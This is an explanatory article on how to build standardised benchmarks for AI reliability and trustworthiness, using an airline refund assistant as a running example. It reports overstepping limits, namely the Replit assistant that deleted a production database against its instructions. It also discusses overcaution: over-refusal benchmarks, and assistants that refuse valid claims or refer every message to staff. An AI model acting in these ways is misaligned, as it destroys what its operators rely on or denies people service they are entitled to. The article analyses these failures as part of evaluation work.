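# Standardised Benchmarks for the Reliability and Trustworthiness of AI in Real Applications and Open-Ended Tasks

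## What reliability, trustworthiness and open-ended tasks are

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a procedure for running and scoring them, so that people can compare systems on the same terms. Researchers have mostly used benchmarks to test what language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) can do, such as answer exam questions or repair software. It is harder to test whether people can depend on these models in daily work. Much of that work is open-ended, meaning that a task has many acceptable answers and no simple rule for telling good answers from bad ones.

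Suppose an airline wants an AI assistant to answer its customers' messages. The assistant can also issue refunds through the booking system, which makes it an agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions through tools. A benchmark for it would have four parts. The tasks might be 100 messages from passengers, each with a booking record attached. The running procedure sets the assistant's instructions, its tools and the number of attempts, or runs, at each task. A scorer, human or automated, judges every reply and refund. The summary score might be "70% of tasks handled correctly".

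The summary score depends on all the other parts, so two airlines that used different instructions or scorers could not compare their 70% scores. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), uses "evaluation protocol" to mean the whole set of procedures, from choosing items to scoring outputs. It advises evaluators to keep the scoring identical in every comparison. However, evaluators may have to word prompts differently for each model if they want to know the best that each can do.

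### The question from Singapore

The Singapore Conference on AI for the Global Good (SCAI), held from 4 to 6 December 2023, produced a compact statement of what such a test should achieve. Singapore's government organised the conference with the Topos Institute, a research organisation, and 42 delegates from universities, companies and governments attended, according to the Ministry of Communications and Information's *Global Experts Identify Critical Questions of AI Development & Deployment at SCAI* (2023). The delegates cut 170 candidate questions to 12 through debate and indicative votes, and collectively wrote a 74-page report within the three days, according to the Topos Institute's *SCAI* (2024). The text does not necessarily represent the views of individual participants or of the organisers, according to its foreword, SCAI (2023). The report is useful for how it frames the problem,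 but it is expert opinion from a short workshop and is not based on experiments.

The first of the twelve questions is how to ensure that AI models and systems are reliable and trustworthy. SCAI's *Reliability & Trustworthiness* defines a reliable system as one that consistently produces outputs in line with a specific, well-defined set of requirements, even in new or changing environments. The delegates' example is a self-driving car that keeps to a set standard of speed and stability in different weather and traffic. The specification is the written form of those requirements, covering what a system must do, what it must not do, and under what conditions. If the airline has not written down who is owed a refund, nobody can say whether the assistant failed when it refused one.

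The delegates treat trustworthiness as a broader matter of the relationship between a system and its users. It includes whether the system behaves as users expect, respects norms of fairness and ethics, and withstands attempts to subvert it. A self-driving car could meet its whole specification and still seem untrustworthy to passengers because it doesn't drive like a human. Reliability is therefore necessary for trustworthiness but not sufficient. The delegates add that the specification must be correct and useful in the user's context. An assistant that applied an unlawful refund policy without error would be perfectly reliable, but customers should not depend on it.

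The delegates' text does not consistently distinguish the trust people feel in a system from the trust it deserves. People can trust a system too much or too little. For example, a fluent, friendly assistant may win more confidence than its record on refunds justifies. A benchmark has to establish whether people are right to depend on the system, which a survey of how much they like it cannot do.

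The conference named standardised benchmarks as a key indicator of progress. These would capture the relevant aspects of reliability and trustworthiness across a broad range of real applications, especially in open-ended tasks. A second indicator was an established process for continually making new, more realistic benchmarks, because developers may end up fitting their systems to the old ones. Progress on standardised benchmarks has been slow. More than two years after the conference, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". The statement appears in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments that ran until March 2026.

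### An older definition from engineering

Engineers defined reliability well before the term was applied to chatbots. *Trustworthiness* (ISO/IEC TS 5723, 2022), a vocabulary from two international standards organisations, gives two definitions. In cybersecurity, reliability is "consistent intended behaviour and results". For systems in general, it is an item's ability to "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions", a definition taken from a 2015 electrotechnical standard. According to the notes, the interval can be calendar time, operating cycles or distance run, provided that the unit is clear, and the conditions include factors such as stress levels and maintenance.

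The conference and the engineers both start from a requirement, but they differ over the conditions in which a system must meet it. ISO/IEC defines reliability relative to conditions named in advance, and defines robustness separately as the ability to maintain performance in varied circumstances. The conference includes robustness in reliability. Suppose the airline names English-language messages as its conditions, tests the assistant on those, and then finds that it mishandles messages in Portuguese. The assistant may still count as reliable under the engineers' definition, but not under the conference's. The conference's definition is closer to what a customer would mean by the word, but the older ISO/IEC definition is much easier to test against, because no one can draw a sample from "new environments" in general. A workable benchmark probably has to combine the two by naming its conditions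 and then deliberately varying them.

The engineering definition also includes a stretch of use without failure, which the conference left out. For the assistant, the natural unit of use is the conversation. If it handles each conversation correctly with probability 0.99, and failures are independent, the chance that it gets through 100 conversations without a failure is 0.99^100, or about 37%. An assistant that scores 99% would therefore probably fail at least one passenger in every hundred.

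The same vocabulary defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations "in a verifiable way" and lists reliability as one of fifteen example characteristics. Requiring verifiability is stricter than anything in the conference's account. A system that met every expectation would still not be trustworthy under this definition if nobody could produce objective evidence that it did, and a benchmark is one way to produce that evidence.

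NIST adopted the longer ISO/IEC definition in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a guide for organisations that build or use AI. The framework's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: "valid and reliable", safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair, which includes keeping harmful bias in check.

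NIST treats the first as a necessary condition of trustworthiness and draws it as the base on which others rest. "Valid" here means that objective evidence confirms that the system meets the requirements of a specific intended use. (That is a property of the system. Construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure, is a property of the test.)

NIST's reason for this ordering is that inaccurate or unreliable systems, and those poorly suited to settings beyond their training, create and increase risks, and so reduce trustworthiness. Reliability also matters because a finding that an assistant is fair or safe describes how it behaved during a test. If its behaviour changes from one run to the next, or from the test to the live mailbox, the finding no longer applies to the assistant the airline is using. Reliability does not guarantee the other characteristics,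 though. NIST regards trustworthiness as only as strong as its weakest characteristic, and notes that improving one can weaken another. The agency is now revising the framework. In July 2025 the White House instructed it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, none of which affects the definition of reliability.

### Why average accuracy does not settle the matter

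Most benchmarks report the share of tasks that a system gets right, but two assistants with the same share can be very different to work with. Suppose both handle 70% of the airline's 100 tasks correctly. The first always fails on the same 30, all of them bookings that involve a second airline. The second has a 30% chance of failing on any task on each attempt. If the airline runs every task five times, the first assistant succeeds on all five runs for 70 tasks, while the second does so for only about 17 (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). The airline could start using the first assistant now and send two-airline bookings to its staff, but with the second it would not know which passengers to send.

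Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) makes the same argument, that a targeted remedy is possible when failures occur on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks but not when they are unpredictable. The comment draws on *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which examines how safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power treat reliability. Besides consistency from run to run, the paper identifies three things that an average leaves out. An agent may succeed with one wording of a request and fail with another that means the same. It may be unable to recognise which tasks it is likely to get wrong, and so never hand them to a person. Its failures may also differ enormously in severity, yet an average counts a badly formatted reply and a deleted database as one failure each. An AI assistant from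 the software company Replit did delete a production database, although its instructions forbade it.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability improved only a little over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose steadily. This evidence is limited to two benchmarks, and Princeton University, in a comment that drew on 14 of the models, described its findings as preliminary. Those 14 models came out between early 2024 and late 2025. Later systems are considerably more capable, so it is unclear how far reliability lags behind accuracy today.

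High accuracy limits how inconsistent an assistant can be, but not how severe its failures are. An assistant that succeeds on 99% of runs cannot be very inconsistent, because it rarely fails. But if in the remaining 1% it refunds ten thousand euros to the wrong person, the airline has a serious problem that the average success rate doesn't show.

### Tasks without an answer key

All of this assumes that someone can tell a success from a failure. That is easy with a multiple-choice question such as this one: "An airline cancels a flight three hours before departure. Under its policy, what may the passenger choose? (A) Nothing. (B) A refund or a seat on another flight. (C) A voucher only." The correct answer is B, and one line of code can score a million answers by comparing each with the answer key.

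A passenger might write to an airline's AI assistant at eleven at night to say that the airline has cancelled her flight from Lisbon, that she is travelling with a small child whose medicine is in the checked luggage, and that they have to be in Oslo by noon. The assistant could respond well in several ways. It could rebook them on the first flight of the morning and explain where to collect the suitcase, first ask whether the child needs the medicine tonight, or refund the ticket and mention that a competitor has an earlier flight. A grader whose answer key contained only one of these replies would mark the other two wrong. Counting the words a reply shares with the key wouldn't help either, because "you are entitled to a hotel room tonight" and "you are not entitled to a hotel room tonight" differ by a single word but have opposite meanings.

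The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science defines open-ended evaluations as those with many possible correct responses, typically in areas that do not divide into discrete tasks or where objective grading criteria are hard to define. The lack of criteria causes most of the difficulty. There are countless correct ways to write a program that sorts a list, but a scorer can run each program and check the result. Only part of the reply to the stranded passenger can be checked this way. A program can use the booking system to check whether the assistant refunded the right amount to the right card, but it takes judgement to decide whether the reply dealt sensibly with the medicine.

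That mixture makes it tempting to score only the refund. The Network's guidance warns that deciding to automate scoring can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can readily score and away from what they set out to measure. It recommends comparing automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample. However, the guidance does not cover agents and refers evaluators elsewhere for them, so evaluating an assistant that both writes to passengers and moves money requires more than one guide.

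### What the conference asked of a specification

The Singapore delegates saw the difficulty, and noted that specifications are especially hard to design for generative AI, where the range of possible outputs is large and automated evaluation is difficult. They still set the bar high. Ideally, according to SCAI, specifications should be:

- standardised, so that different evaluators apply the same ones
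- reproducible
- lightweight, meaning cheap and quick to use
- as close as possible to the actual tasks that the system will perform
- complete, in that they capture all relevant aspects of the desired behaviour, including bias as well as average accuracy

The delegates also wanted systems to be evaluated in environments that reflect real settings, including end-to-end tests with users where appropriate. Their list doesn't separate demands that apply mainly to the written statement of what a system must do, such as completeness, from those that apply mainly to the test built from it, such as lightness.

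A month-long trial with real passengers would come closest to actual use and reveal the most behaviour, but it would be expensive, and another airline could not repeat it under the same conditions. A test using a hundred stored messages and fixed scoring is cheap and repeatable, but it leaves out the passenger who misreads the assistant's offer and replies angrily.

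## Writing down what the system must do

To write a specification for its assistant, the airline has to turn "can we rely on it?" into requirements that somebody can check. This mostly requires knowledge of refunds and passengers, and very little knowledge of language models.

### From a question to requirements

The airline should start with the decision that the score will inform. It might want to choose between two suppliers, or to find out whether the assistant can issue refunds without staff approving each one. A ranking is enough to choose a supplier but not to remove staff approval, because the better of two assistants may still issue refunds wrongly far too often. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) presents the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), a coalition at Virginia State University that tries to make the link between test results and decisions explicit.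 FRAME's "metrics hub" is meant to turn those results into evidence that decision-makers can interpret for their own purposes.

Suppose the decision is whether the assistant may issue refunds of up to €500 on its own. The airline next names the users and the conditions. Its passengers write in English or Portuguese, at any hour, about bookings that may involve a second airline. Some are angry, some have lost their booking code, and a few want money to which they have no right. The booking system is occasionally down. The score will cover only what is on this list. (Which messages to draw from within it is a separate problem of sampling.)

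The third step is to write down the required and forbidden behaviour precisely enough that two people reading the same conversation would agree on whether the assistant complied. "Be helpful" is too vague, but "tell the passenger every option that the policy gives them" comes much closer. Forbidden behaviour needs its own entries because an assistant can do everything the airline requires and still do something it shouldn't. For example, it might pay the right refund but reveal the home address of another passenger on the booking in the same message.

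Finally, the airline estimates what each kind of failure costs. The result might look like this:

| Requirement | The assistant must | The assistant must not | Cost of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct refunds | Pay the amount due under the policy, to the card that paid | Refund a booking twice or exceed €500 | About €150 for an average wrong payment |
| Identity checks | Confirm the booking code and email address before discussing a booking | Reveal one passenger's details to another | No sensible price; the airline sets a strict limit |
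| Truthful and complete replies | State every option that the policy gives the passenger | Invent a rule or make a promise outside the policy | From a few euros to a missed connection |
| Equal treatment | Offer the same terms in the same circumstances | Vary the terms with a passenger's name, nationality or language | No sensible price; the airline sets a strict limit |
| Referral to a person when unsure | Pass the conversation to staff with a summary | Refer cases that it could settle correctly | About €5 of staff time for a needless referral |

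The costs also define "unsure" in the last row. If a wrong payment costs €150, a referral costs €5 and staff always get the answer right, the assistant should refer any case where its probability of error is above 5/150, or about 3.3%. The airline can then check whether the assistant refers the cases above this threshold and settles the ones below it. The assistant can follow this rule only if its estimates of its own chance of error are roughly right.

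Two rows have a strict limit instead of a price. An assistant that exceeds either limit fails, whatever its results on the other rows. If the airline put a price on leaks of personal data, enough quick and correct refunds would make up for any number of leaks.

Equal treatment is probably the hardest requirement to write. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), an American civil rights group, met this problem when it tested several house-recommending language models for racial steering, which means directing buyers to different neighbourhoods according to their race. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which 17 other organisations also signed, argues that the highest-stakes decisions come at the very start of an evaluation, when evaluators define what to measure and why. If that definition leaves out discrimination, even a well-run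 test can miss it.

NFHA distinguishes two kinds of discrimination, and the airline would need a different test for each. Disparate treatment means identical inputs get different outputs depending on a person's protected group, which the airline can test for by sending the same message under different names. Disparate impact means outcomes are worse for one group even though the system applies the same rule to everybody. For example, if the assistant fails on messages with many spelling mistakes, passengers writing in a second language will get fewer refunds, and swapping names would not reveal it. The letter reports no figures from the housing test, so it is weak evidence of how common such failures are.

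The group also wants legal and compliance teams to help set the objectives, and guidance on what to do when a test uncovers harm. The airline's lawyers are more likely than its engineers to know what it owes a passenger after a cancellation. And if its managers decide before the test how many wrong refunds would mean that staff must keep approving refunds, they will find it harder to explain away a bad result.

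### Checking that the test measures the requirement

A good specification can still lead to a bad test. Suppose the airline tests "truthful and complete replies" with 200 multiple-choice questions about its refund policy. An assistant could answer 95% of them correctly and still omit the hotel room when it writes to a stranded passenger. The score would be a sound measure of how well the assistant knows the policy but would have low construct validity as a measure of complete replies. Psychologists developed construct validity for properties that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. In AI, "reasoning", "safety" and "trustworthiness" can't be observed directly either.

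Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how benchmark developers deal with it. They searched 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. A language model helped screen the candidates, and 29 experts then reviewed the 445 papers that introduced a suitable benchmark.

Nearly every paper had at least one weakness. About 22% did not define the property they set out to measure. Of the definitions in the rest, 47.8% were contested, meaning that the property has many possible definitions or no clear one, as with "harmlessness". So only about two benchmarks in five had a widely accepted definition (0.782 × 0.522 ≈ 0.41). Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity.

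These percentages are approximate. For the 46 papers that had two expert reviewers, agreement between the reviewers was moderate (0.52 on a scale that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and everything since 2024. But even if the figures were far off, many benchmarks would still lack an agreed definition of what they measure.

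Bean and colleagues turned their findings into eight recommendations, each with a checklist:

1. Define the phenomenon precisely, state what the definition excludes, and measure its components separately.
2. Measure that phenomenon and nothing else. If a model fails because it can't produce the required output format, the score is partly a measure of formatting.
3. Build a set of tasks that represents the whole range of possible tasks.
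4. Acknowledge the limitations of any dataset taken from an earlier benchmark or exam.
5. Prepare for contamination, where a system has met the test tasks before the test.
6. Use statistical methods to compare models.
7. Analyse the errors, to see whether they come from the phenomenon itself or from something unrelated.
8. Justify the construct validity of the benchmark by explaining each link from definition to task to score.

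They tried the list on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and judged the benchmark generally valid as a measure of performance on school mathematics. They were more cautious about treating the score as a measure of logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension. The airline could make a similar mistake by treating a good score on refunds as evidence of good customer service.

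The review covers what developers wrote about their benchmarks. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) examined how benchmarks rank models. They reasoned that two benchmarks for bias should rank models in roughly the same order, while a benchmark for bias and one for reasoning should agree less. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, excluded eight benchmarks that were too easy or too sensitive to formatting, and compared the rankings on the remaining 48.

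Benchmarks for the same capability mostly ranked the models alike, although reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as they agreed with one another. Benchmarks for the same safety property often disagreed, and many of the correlations were close to zero or negative for bias, refusal of harmful requests and detection of unsafe content. Two buyers who picked different bias benchmarks could therefore get very different rankings.

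BBQ, a popular bias benchmark, shows how this can happen. In a typical item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must answer which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model may choose John, but so may a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with the reasoning benchmarks than with the other bias benchmarks. Developers often report BBQ as their only measure of bias when they release a model.

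Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, using the same answer and scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as testing the same concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). If the airline used one automated grader for both truthfulness and equal treatment, the grader might make the two scores rise and fall together.

A weak correlation does not prove that a benchmark is bad. Bias may be several different things, so two sound tests of it could disagree, as Desai and colleagues themselves point out. This is a reason to write narrow requirements. "The same refund whatever the passenger's name" leaves much less room for two tests to disagree than "unbiased" does.

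### Lists of trust properties

An airline can start from existing lists of what makes an AI system trustworthy. Two influential ones came with benchmarks for language models. DecodingTrust, from 2023, covered toxicity, stereotypes, fairness, privacy, machine ethics and three forms of robustness. TrustLLM, from 2024, named truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, machine ethics, transparency and accountability, and tested models on the first six. The models they tested are long out of date, but the categories are still in use.

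Both lists overlap with NIST's seven characteristics on fairness, privacy and resistance to attack. They differ from NIST's most on the system's purpose. NIST's base characteristic, "valid and reliable", refers to a specific intended use, whereas DecodingTrust and TrustLLM tested general-purpose models with no particular use in view, so neither has a heading that would naturally cover a wrong refund. NIST also includes accountability and transparency, which depend as much on the organisation around a model as on the model itself. That may be why TrustLLM named them without testing them. For the airline, they might require it to record every refund and to tell passengers that they are writing to a machine.

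The same word can also mean different things in two lists. One fairness test in DecodingTrust gives a model a person's age, sex, race and education, and asks it to predict whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year. The score depends on how much the predictions differ between groups. Desai and colleagues found that scores on this test correlated more strongly with knowledge benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, and that models with higher knowledge scores tended to do worse on it. They suggest this is because a model with more knowledge of real inequality will predict larger gaps. The test has little to do with whether two passengers with the same cancelled flight get the same offer.

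Measurement has not kept up with the lists either. NIST has run hundreds of evaluations of thousands of AI systems, typically focused on accuracy and robustness. Measures of bias, interpretability and transparency are still under investigation. NIST has also started a public catalogue, *AI Metrics and Measurement Methods*, that links each metric to the characteristic it serves. One entry, under "secure and resilient", is the percentage of viewpoints from which a deliberately deceptive object fools an image classifier. That metric would not help an airline test its mailbox, but the airline could use a catalogue of this kind to see which of its requirements already have a metric.

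### When requirements conflict

In its risk framework, NIST describes systems as undesirable if they are highly secure but unfair, accurate but impossible to interpret, or secure, private and transparent but inaccurate. Developers and the organisations that deploy their systems may also see the same characteristic differently. A supplier might be proud that its assistant almost never pays a wrong refund, while the airline notices that the assistant sends half of the airline's passengers to the call centre.

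The conflict between caution and helpfulness is the best documented. Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks that reward a model for refusing harmful requests with benchmarks that penalise it for refusing harmless ones. The rankings were strongly inversely related, so the models that were best at refusing harmful requests tended to be the worst at answering harmless ones. A model that refused everything would get the top score on a benchmark that tested only harmful requests. The entry on needless referrals in the airline's table prevents a similar problem. Without it, an assistant that passed every message to staff would have a perfect record on refunds and identity checks.

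Privacy can also conflict with equal treatment. To find out whether passengers of some nationalities or religions get worse outcomes than others, the airline has to know each passenger's group, and it may have promised not to collect that information. Testing with invented passengers solves part of the problem, because the airline can choose their names and backgrounds. These tests will reveal disparate treatment, but not necessarily disparate impact, which depends on how real passengers write and what they ask for.

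To settle such conflicts, the airline has to decide how many needless referrals it would accept to avoid one wrong refund. More careful measurement can't replace that decision, which belongs in the specification.

### NIST's TEVV-Athlon framework

*The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) is a draft method for working through these choices. NIST, the American standards institute, published it in August and took comments until 6 October. TEVV stands for "test, evaluation, verification and validation". An organisation that follows the method builds its own assessment, called a TEVV-Athlon, from "Events" and "Tools" that test the system and produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. For the airline, an Event could be a batch of simulated conversations, a Tool could be the booking system's log, and the resulting data could be used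 for a Block on correct refunds.

*NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) describes the method's four stages from a risk consultant's point of view. In "articulate and organize", the organisation states its objectives and arranges the evaluation around them. The airline would arrange its evaluation around the decision about refunds of up to €500. In "define and construct", it would decide what to measure and build the tests, much as the table above starts to do. It would run the tests in "apply and measure". In "synthesize and interrogate", it would interpret the results and ask whether they support the decision.

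Marks thinks that last stage may be the most important for people who work in compliance. Before relying on any result, Marks would ask what the organisation was trying to learn, why it chose these measurements, what assumptions or limitations affected the results, and what it left untested. A supplier's impressive benchmark score often leaves the airline's policy untested, because the supplier has never seen it.

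The draft also discusses Goodhart's Law, the observation that a measure can stop being a good one once people treat it as a target. If the airline paid its supplier a bonus for a low rate of wrong refunds, the supplier could earn it by making the assistant refuse more claims, including valid ones. According to Marks, NIST recommends several complementary kinds of evaluation and stresses real-world testing. But because the framework is flexible, two airlines could both follow it faithfully and produce assessments that nobody can compare.

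### One trust score or a profile for each use

People disagree about whether that trade-off is worthwhile. Some want a common test that gives every AI system a comparable score, and others want a profile of requirements fitted to each use.

Buyers have the most to gain from a common score. A small airline can't afford to build its own benchmark, and without a shared one it has only the supplier's word. A common test is also harder to rig, since a company that writes its own test can leave out the questions it would fail. Marks, who favours tailoring, accepts that auditors, executives and regulators have reasonable grounds for wanting consistent evidence. Alongside its flexible framework, NIST runs common tests in a programme called AITE. It tests models that developers submit and publishes a leaderboard that names each one, with its scores and their uncertainty. NIST (2026) also lists terminology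 and methods of evaluation among the areas where others have called for AI standards most urgently.

Profiles are useful because the same failure costs different amounts in different places. For example, suppose two assistants each handle 10,000 conversations a month. The cautious one makes 1,000 needless referrals and 20 wrong payments, and the bold one makes 100 needless referrals and 100 wrong payments. With the costs in the table, the cautious assistant costs the airline €8,000 (1,000 × €5 + 20 × €150) and the bold one €15,500. At a budget airline where an average wrong payment costs only €30, the cautious assistant costs €5,600 and the bold one €3,500. Each assistant behaves the same way at both airlines, but the first airline should choose the cautious one and the budget airline the bold one. A universal score that ranked either assistant first would mislead one of the airlines.

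Much of the industry prefers flexibility. TechNet (2025), an association of technology executives, welcomed an earlier NIST plan for a general standard because it would help practitioners design suitable tests instead of prescribing them. TechNet has an interest in this, since its members include companies whose products a prescriptive standard would test. But NIST's own reason for the plan was that AI and the methods for testing it are changing too fast for detailed rules. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI developers support, asked for both harmonised global standards and separate, detailed guidance for advanced general-purpose systems.

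The two sides disagree more about the single number than about the test behind it. Airlines could share definitions, tasks and a procedure for running them, publish a separate result for each row of the table, and let each buyer apply its own costs and limits. NIST is planning a related profile to help operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water, communicate their trustworthiness requirements to developers. Such individual requirements could build on common minimums. NFHA, for example, wants a mandatory check for discriminatory outputs wherever civil rights law applies, and stricter standards for uses such as housing, lending and healthcare.

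Buyers could still rank some assistants from separate results. If one assistant does at least as well as another on every row and better on one, no buyer has a reason to prefer the other, however much each row matters to them. When each assistant is better on a different row, as with the cautious and the bold one, the order depends on how much each row matters to the buyer. In that case, a single score would only hide whose priorities the benchmark's designers had used.

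## Choosing tasks that represent real use

The choice of tasks can largely determine a benchmark score. An assistant that answers simple questions well but handles complicated refunds badly will score well or badly depending on how many of each the benchmark includes. If an airline wants to know how the assistant would handle its customers' emails, the tasks have to represent those emails, or the airline has to correct for the difference.

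### Sampling the airline's mailbox

The airline first defines its population, meaning all the work that the score should cover. This is every conversation within the specification's conditions over a full year, including those that staff found difficult. The period is a full year because passengers send different messages during a strike or a summer weekend than in a quiet week in February. Old messages are still an imperfect guide, since passengers may write differently to a machine than to a person.

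A random draw of 100 conversations would consist mostly of the most common questions. If 2% of conversations are fraudulent claims, the draw would contain about two of them, with a 13% chance of containing none (0.98^100). The airline therefore divides the population into types of conversation (strata), records how common each type is and how serious a failure would be, and draws a set number of conversations from each. Selection within each stratum should still be random, because employees choosing by hand will probably pick clear or memorable examples.

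With invented figures, a test of 100 tasks might turn out like this:

| Type of conversation | Share of traffic | Tasks in the test | Correct | Average cost of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple questions | 60% | 20 | 19 (95%) | €5 |
| Ordinary refunds and rebookings | 30% | 30 | 27 (90%) | €20 |
| Bookings with a second airline | 8% | 30 | 15 (50%) | €100 |
| Fraudulent claims | 2% | 20 | 9 (45%) | €300 |

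The assistant got 70 of the 100 tasks right, but half of those tasks came from the two hardest types, which make up only a tenth of the traffic. To estimate how it would do in the mailbox, the airline multiplies each success rate by that type's share of traffic and adds the results:

0.60 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.50 + 0.02 × 0.45 ≈ 0.89

The same 100 runs therefore give a score of 70% or 89%. The airline should expect the assistant to handle about 89% of next month's conversations correctly. The 70% applies only to this mixture of tasks, so it would be wrong to report it as the assistant's success rate with passengers.

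A traffic-weighted score does not include the cost of each failure. Over 10,000 conversations a month, this assistant would fail 1,110 times at a cost of €80,500, and the two rarest types would account for 91% of that cost. Suppose a rival assistant gets 17, 27, 18 and 14 tasks right in the four strata. It scores 76% on the raw test and 84% when weighted by traffic. Its traffic-weighted score is lower than the first assistant's 89%, but its failures cost less, at €60,500 a month.

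The rival also ranks first on the raw test, but only because the airline happened to add extra tasks of the types where failures are expensive. If it had added hundreds of rude but harmless messages instead, the raw score would have had little relation to the cost of failures. It is safer to choose the number of tasks needed to measure each type well and apply the weights afterwards.

The weighted score is less precise when a common stratum contains few tasks. In this test, one more mistake on a simple question would lower the score by three percentage points, compared with a tenth of a point for one more mistake on a fraudulent claim. An airline that mainly wanted the traffic-weighted score should test a larger number of simple questions.

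Fraud is also hard to weight because its frequency depends on the assistant. Once a trick works, people will repeat it, and fraud could grow from 2% of traffic to 10%. The airline would do better to set a separate limit for the fraud stratum than to weight it by last year's share. A benchmark that many airlines share can't be weighted in advance for each buyer's traffic, so buyers need a separate result for each stratum as well as for each requirement.

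### How three benchmarks found their tasks

Designers of public benchmarks have no single source of real tasks to sample from, so they have to define the population of tasks in another way. *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses a taxonomy of medical work. It cites a review which found that about 64% of evaluations of language models in healthcare covered only licensing exams and diagnosis, and that just 5% used real patient records. The taxonomy was designed to cover more of the job, and 29 clinicians checked it. They assigned 96.7% of its subcategories to the intended category and rated its coverage at 4.21 out of 5. The final version has five categories, 22 subcategories and 121 "tasks", each of which is a kind of work, such as writing discharge instructions, rather than a single test item.

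OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) selects occupations by their economic value. It starts with the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, it takes the mainly digital occupations whose workers earn the most in total. An occupation counted as mainly digital if a language model classified at least 60% of its activities as digital, after weighting them by relevance, importance and frequency. The 44 selected occupations together earn $3 trillion a year.

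Another OpenAI team, Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026), came closest to sampling real use. *HealthBench Professional* started with 15,079 examples built around conversations between physicians and ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of the chatbot for medical staff. According to OpenMFM's review of the work, also titled *HealthBench Professional* (2026), 190 physicians in 50 countries contributed. Some used the chatbot in their routine work, while others deliberately tried to make it fail.

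Bedi and colleagues assembled 35 smaller benchmarks, of which 17 already existed, five were adapted from existing datasets and 13 were new. Each of the 22 subcategories has at least one benchmark, but 15 have only one, so a single unrepresentative dataset could distort a model's apparent performance in a whole area of work.

For GDPval, professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. Each task asks for a finished product, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck, and often includes reference files. The average task would take a professional seven hours. At least three people reviewed each task.

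Soskin Hicks and colleagues chose the benchmark's 525 tasks to make the test hard. Conversations that were difficult for recent OpenAI models are about 3.5 times as common in the benchmark as in the pool they were drawn from, and about a third of the tasks are adversarial.

| Benchmark | Size | Source of the tasks | Latest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedHELM | 35 benchmarks in 22 subcategories | Existing and new medical datasets, arranged by a taxonomy that clinicians checked | May 2025: DeepSeek R1 won 66% of comparisons with other models |
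| GDPval | 1,320 tasks, 220 of them public | Past work of professionals in 44 occupations | October 2025: experts rated 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than a professional's |
| HealthBench Professional | 525 tasks | Physicians' conversations with a chatbot | November 2026: medians for ten leading models ran from 47.0 (medical calculation) to 69.1 (patient communication), out of 100 |

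Developers have since released much stronger models than those in the MedHELM and GDPval rows, so these two scores are of little use for choosing a model today. The three headline results are also not comparable, because one counts wins against other models, one compares a model's work with a human's, and one counts points on a list of criteria.

None of the headline scores reflects how often people do each kind of work. When Bedi and colleagues average over their 35 benchmarks, administration gets 14% of the weight because it has five benchmarks, and clinical decision support gets 29% because it has ten. Most models did much worse at administration (0.53 to 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1) than at communicating with patients (0.76 to 0.89), so the overall average would overstate how well they would perform for a hospital that mainly wanted help with billing codes. Similarly, GDPval has the same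 number of tasks for every occupation, however many people work in it.

GDPval's population of tasks is also narrower than its occupation names suggest. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded work that involves communication between people, proprietary software, personal data or extensive tacit knowledge. Each request contains all the context a model needs, whereas people at work often have to find out what the job is. The models did worse when the researchers removed some of that context. These exclusions would leave out most of the airline assistant's job, which involves talking to passengers, using the company's own booking system and often working out what someone wants.

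### What enrichment does to a score

HealthBench Professional shows how much an enriched task set can change the result. In April 2026, GPT-5.4 running inside ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0, while specialist physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. OpenMFM reports that the chatbot beat the physicians by 69.0 to 55.7 on typical conversations from routine work. On difficult conversations from routine work, the two were statistically tied, so whether the chatbot is better than a physician depends on which conversations a clinic expects.

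The adversarial tasks lower the scores further. Corti, a company that sells a competing medical system, reports that GPT-5.4 on its own scored 30.3 on those tasks and 48.1 on the whole benchmark. If the adversarial tasks make up exactly a third of the benchmark, the model must have scored about 57 on the rest. Corti has an interest in making OpenAI's model look weak, but scores would be expected to fall when physicians try to break a system.

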